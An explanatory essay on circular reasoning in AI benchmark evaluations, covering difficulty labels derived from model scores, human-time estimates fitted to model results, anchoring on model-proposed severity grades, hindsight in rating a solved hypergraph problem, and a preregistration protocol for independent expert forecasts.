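Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 100 questions, labels the ones it failed "hard", and reports that the model does badly on hard questions. The report is uninformative because no result could have contradicted it. Checking a result against a difficulty judgment that model results helped to shape is called circularity. It is rarely this obvious in published evaluations. Model results usually influence the judgment through a formula, a language model's opinion, a reviewer's change of mind, or an expert's memory of what earlier models got wrong.

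### Labels computed from model scores

Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LingLanMedBench*, tested 14 language models on 25,620 items about traditional Chinese medicine. They then used the same models' scores to calculate how difficult each item was:

$$D = (1-\mu) + 0.5\,\sigma$$

Here μ is the item's average score across the 14 models and σ is the variance of those scores. The 400 items with the highest *D* in each of 13 subtasks became the "hard" subset. The highest overall score was 51.1 on the full benchmark and 31.9 on the hard subset. Hua and colleagues describe the general fall in scores as "a consistent degradation under increased difficulty".

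Scores on the hard subset would have fallen about as much even if every item were equally hard, because the filter selects items that the models failed. If 14 models each had an independent 50% chance of solving each of 2,000 items, they would average about 31% on the 400 lowest-scoring items, but 50% if they tried those items again. The real items surely differ in difficulty, so luck explains only part of the real fall. Running the 14 models again on the hard subset would show how much, at about a fifth of the cost of the first run.

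Difficulty labels based on other models' results avoid this problem, but wrong answer keys can still distort them. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) used results from thousands of language models on a public leaderboard to label the three parts of *Easy2Hard-Bench* that lack human results. A new model contributed nothing to those labels, so its own luck can't make them match its results. But an item with a wrong answer key gets a very high difficulty, and the new model fails it too, so the label and the result agree even though the item doesn't measure capability.

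A language model can also write the labels directly. Ding and colleagues mention OlympicArena, a benchmark whose problems were sorted by language models into three levels according to the abilities they seemed to require. Such labels may not be independent, even though no test results go into them, because models' opinions about difficulty are related to their own failures. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate their own effort and ability on 38 kinds of task. These ratings generally predicted wrong answers at least as well as the models' stated confidence did. The models made most of the ratings after answering, but ratings made beforehand were also informative.

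If a model labels a chemistry question hard because its training data included little on the topic, another model trained on similar text will probably fail the question too. The label would then be a useful prediction but poor evidence that the benchmark measures skill at chemistry, because the label and the failure may only reflect a gap in both models' training data.

### Human times inferred from model results

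Timing skilled people is expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate how long tasks take people from how well models do on them. They first fit an item response model to the successes and failures of many models on several benchmarks, which gives every task a difficulty *b*. For METR's tasks, which already have human times *h*, they then fit a line:

$$\log h = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}$$

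The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra point of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26. Applying the same line to other benchmarks gives estimated times for tasks that nobody has timed.

This is a legitimate way to estimate times, and people can check it. Liu and colleagues compared their estimates for Cybench with the times of the first human teams to solve each challenge, and 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the recorded time. This is a real test because the teams' times weren't derived from the models' results. But the sample was small (only 13, 26 or 39 of Cybench's 40 challenges can produce that percentage), and it left out every challenge that no model solved, so the method is least tested on the hardest challenges.

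Checking models against the estimated times is circular. Suppose a programming task takes a person 20 minutes, but its tests reject correct solutions. Models keep failing it, so its difficulty comes out three points too high, which multiplies the estimated time by about 11.5, to nearly four hours. An evaluator who compares success with task length will see models failing a four-hour task, as expected. If somebody had timed a person on the task, the failures would have looked surprising, and the evaluator might have found the faulty tests.

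Liu and colleagues also find that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every six months, and present this as independent validation of METR's trend. It is only partly independent. Results from other benchmarks helped determine how fast the models improved, but METR's human times determine how that improvement translates into hours. If METR had overestimated how long its longest tasks take people, both methods would show task lengths growing too fast. Timing people on a random sample of the new tasks would be a much better test.

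### Severity grades that a model proposes first

Severity grades measure harm rather than difficulty, but they show how a model's opinion can influence a human judgment. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes three sources of severity grades for the flaws that Claude finds in open-source software. Claude assigns a grade when it analyses the flaw, an outside security firm may assign another when it reviews the finding, and the software's maintainers sometimes assign a third.

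Reviewers who see the model's grade may stay too close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that expert contractors had given exactly the same grade as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reported on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, most of them from outside firms, confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and rated 1,094 of those (69%) high or critical.

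Maintainers have agreed with the model less often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings graded by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes an analysis of 27 publicly catalogued flaws. The final grade was lower than the model's for 13 of them and higher for one, and only one of the eight flaws the model graded critical kept that grade. The maintainers of Temporal Server changed one flaw from critical to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

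Anchoring could explain why the contractors agreed with the model so much more than the maintainers did, but it is unclear whether the contractors saw the model's grade before choosing their own. The gap could also arise because the figures cover different sets of flaws. Maintainers also know how people use their software, which the code alone often doesn't reveal, and they may be reluctant to call flaws in their own work critical.

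Removing the model's grade from a random half of the reports could measure the effect. With about 115 reports in each half, this experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in agreement from 89% to 75%. Until someone runs it, the maintainer's grade is better for evaluating the model. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy also generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree.

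### A problem that lost its rating after a model solved it

Experts can also revise a judgment once they know the result. One example is Will Brian's problem about constructing large hypergraphs, which are sets of points together with groups of those points. Brian had placed it in the lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", of Epoch AI's collection of open problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it in March 2026, making it the first problem in the collection that AI solved. In July, Epoch AI removed it because, "in hindsight", it did not meet the minimum bar for notability.

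The first rating may simply have been wrong. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* states that the problem fell short "regardless of the content of the AI solution". The published definition of the lowest tier supports this, since it requires a problem to be at least ten years old, and Brian and his co-author published this one in 2019. A rater could see that it is too recent without knowing about the solution. Contributors had also rated their own problems for the pilot version, and they might well overrate questions they had worked on for years.

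The other explanation is that the model's success lowered the rating. When Epoch AI removed a different problem in March, it described its bar as a result that would be publishable in its own right. Brian thought a solution to the hypergraph problem would be publishable both before and after he saw one, so the problem seems to have met that bar. The ten-year rule appeared in the description of the full benchmark in July, after the model had succeeded. AI had produced solutions to both of the problems that Epoch AI removed for being too minor, while Epoch AI removed the unsolved problems in its record of changes because of trouble with the checking programs. Brian didn't lower his opinion of the hypergraph problem, and called it "a problem I find very interesting" after seeing the solution.

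Two removals are weak evidence, because minor problems are probably easier to solve, so a fair reviewer would also tend to remove solved ones. The age rule is a good enough reason for the removal, but given the timing, the solution may have influenced the rule. It would help to know whether Epoch AI applied the rule to every unsolved problem in the lowest tier. If it kept one from 2019 or later, it would be much more plausible that the solution influenced the rule.

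Experts can make this kind of revision in good faith. In a 1975 study, *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred judged it more likely than those who weren't told. They were largely unaware of this effect, called hindsight bias, and it persisted when he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome.

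A proof can have the same effect on judgments of difficulty, because it shows the approach that works and leaves out the ones that failed. Brian had wondered whether the model's approach might be possible, but "it seemed hard to work out". After seeing it succeed, he would struggle to say how hard the problem had been. Reviewers who say they would have rejected a problem regardless of the solution may be right, but Fischhoff's participants couldn't tell how much knowing the outcome had affected them.

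Epoch AI had tried to guard against changing its standards later. When it released the pilot version, it called the benchmark "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems and listed five caveats that might apply to future solutions:

- people might have done the important part of the work
- an existing result might already have contained most of the solution
- a company might have used a huge amount of computing power
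- a checking program might have accepted something less than the intended achievement
- AI might be unusually good at problems whose solutions a program can check

This is good practice because a caveat written before a success is harder to dismiss as an excuse. But none of the five covers the reason Epoch AI gave in July, that a problem turned out to be less notable than its contributor thought. For the full benchmark, Epoch AI chose the lower tier whenever more than one seemed plausible, partly because downgrading a problem after somebody solved it would be disappointing. That should make downgrades rarer but also make some ratings too low.

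Removing solved problems as too minor can also distort the record. Suppose a tier has ten problems and AI solves four. If reviewers then remove two of the four, the recorded solve rate falls from 40% to 25% (two of eight). If they do this repeatedly, AI will seem unable to solve notable problems, however many it solves. An evaluator can avoid this by using the original ratings in the main analysis and publishing any revisions next to them.

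Some judgments can only be made after a problem is solved. Epoch AI points out that nobody can know in advance which problems require new theory. Such judgments can help us understand what a model did, as long as nobody presents them as forecasts.

The models' attempts measure difficulty in a way that isn't affected by hindsight. After the first solution, Epoch AI gave the hypergraph problem to six other models, four times each. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 solved it in five of their 12 attempts, while three older models failed all 12 of theirs. The problem was hard for AI shortly before it was solved, regardless of how important it was to mathematicians.

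### What experts may know about AI

Every expert has heard something about what AI can do, so it may seem that no forecast can be independent any more. But not all of this knowledge undermines the check. It helps to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from an item's demands, such as the algebra it requires, to the expert's forecast, because the expert reads the item and judges it. Another runs from the demands to the model's result, because the model fails if it can't meet them. If these are the only arrows, any agreement beyond chance between forecasts and results comes from the demands. The trouble comes from other arrows:

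| Additional arrow | Example | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| General news about AI → forecast | An expert hears that models have improved and makes every item one point easier | None, because the order of the items stays the same |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of AI → forecast | An expert rates spatial puzzles as harder because models are bad at them | Better predictions, but weaker evidence about what the test measures |
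| Earlier models' results on the same items → forecast | An expert has seen which questions last year's models failed | Wrong answer keys and shared weaknesses can create agreement |
| The tested model's result → forecast | An expert lowers a rating after the model succeeds | Defeats the check |
| Forecast → the tested model's result | The prompt says that an item is very hard, and the model gives up early | Defeats the check |

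Experts can't avoid the problem in the second row. The best solution is to ask them separately how hard the item would be for a particular kind of person and how likely a particular model is to solve it. Answers about people are better for testing what the benchmark measures, because answers about models show how well experts understand AI and can be accurate even if the benchmark is badly flawed. For example, an expert who knows that models lose points for writing fractions where the grading program requires decimals will predict those failures correctly, even though the failures don't reflect mathematical ability.

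Bloom's selection of 68 Erdős problems is a fairly mild case. He knew which problems AI had solved, and that may have affected his views about what kinds of mathematics are hard for AI. But all 652 problems he chose from were still open, so knowing that AI hadn't solved them couldn't help him choose among them. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, knew that models had failed the questions they were scoring.

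An evaluator who suspects that experts relied on an earlier model's results can test for it. Suppose the earlier model's results correlate at 0.6 with a new model's results and at 0.5 with the experts' ratings. If the ratings were just a noisy copy of the earlier results, their expected correlation with the new results would be only 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If the experts judged the items for themselves, their ratings should predict both models' results about equally well, provided that the two sets of results are equally noisy. A correlation near 0.5 with the new results would therefore be reassuring, but experts who had learned from many earlier models could also predict both equally well.

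### A protocol for independent forecasts

A good study can be simple. Suppose a university wants to check a benchmark of 85 unpublished mathematics problems. It should recruit at least three specialists who neither work for an AI developer nor wrote the problems, and who haven't seen any model's attempts at them. The specialists should work separately, so that one confident person doesn't influence the rest. They shouldn't see the solutions, because solutions make problems look easier. Each should note what they have heard about AI's performance on similar problems, so that the organisers can check whether those who had heard the most gave noticeably different difficulty ratings.

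The instructions should say who the specialists are judging difficulty for, for example a second-year doctoral student with a day to spend on each problem. People judge difficulty better by comparison, so the specialists can rank the problems in sets of seven. If each problem appears in six sets, there will be 73 sets to divide among the specialists, which will take about 12 hours in total at ten minutes per set. They should give a brief reason for the hardest choice in each set. They should estimate the chance that a named model will solve each problem only after finishing the comparisons, so that thinking about AI doesn't affect their answers about people.

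The organisers then lock the ratings before running any model. They can do this without revealing the ratings by publishing a hash, a short string that a program computes from the ratings file. Changing even one rating produces a different hash, so once the organisers release the file, anyone can check that it is the original. The file should also contain a long random number, because ten problems have only about 3.6 million possible orders, and a computer could otherwise quickly try them all and find the one that matches the hash.

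Anthropic's record of software flaws shows how this can work. Each entry is a hash of a document that includes any severity grades Claude and the outside firm had given by then. If the firm later changes its grade, the published page shows the new one, marked as revised, next to the original. Anthropic also never removes a hash from the record. Without that rule, someone could lock several different forecasts and reveal only the most accurate.

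The dates in that record are less reliable. Anthropic (2026) warns that an entry's "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Garrity found in September that the record had received only two bulk updates, so the dates shown for revealing findings weren't the days they appeared. A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since the hash was published, but it doesn't prove when the hash was published. The university should therefore post its hash on a public registry that records the date and that the university doesn't control.

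Before testing begins, the organisers should also publish their planned analysis. They should specify the models, the number of attempts, the time and spending limits, and the main statistic, such as a rank correlation. The models should be ones that are likely to solve some of the problems and fail others, judging by their results on other benchmarks. The analysis should compare the experts' ratings with a trivial predictor, such as the length of the problem, because ratings that predict no better than that add little. The organisers should also state what result would count against the benchmark. They can still run other analyses afterwards, but they should say which ones were unplanned.

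Graders should know neither the difficulty ratings nor which model wrote each answer. Otherwise a grader might distrust a correct proof because the problem was rated very hard. Anyone who decides whether a problem is faulty should not have this information either. If they know that a model failed an "easy" problem, they may look harder for an excuse to remove it, and removing enough of those problems will make almost any set of forecasts look accurate. They should review a mixture of expected and surprising results without knowing which is which, and the published analysis should report the correlation both with and without the removed problems.

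The number of problems needed depends on how strong a correlation the organisers want to be able to detect. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means that if the true correlation is as strong as they assume, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. For a correlation *r*, the approximate number is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3$$

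| Correlation to detect | Problems needed | 95% confidence interval if the study finds exactly that correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 0.06 to 0.33 |

The intervals show that 29 problems are enough to detect a fairly strong relationship but far too few to measure it precisely. A rank correlation needs slightly more problems than the formula gives, and so does a benchmark with many similar problems, because each similar problem adds less new information.

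The formula uses the correlation the study would observe, which is weaker than the true one because of noise. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are the same as in the earlier example of eight problems, three raters and 20 attempts per problem give an expected correlation of about 0.49, and 30 problems are enough. With one rater and one attempt per problem, the expected correlation drops to about 0.25, and the study needs about 126 problems. Extra attempts are usually cheap, so when good problems are scarce, it makes sense to run the models many times on each one.

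Finally, the organisers should publish all the original ratings and the result of every attempt, including attempts that ran out of time or money. Epoch AI showed failed AI attempts on the pages for its open problems until June 2026. The pages still report solutions and notable partial progress, but readers can no longer use them to compare how often models failed on problems in different tiers.
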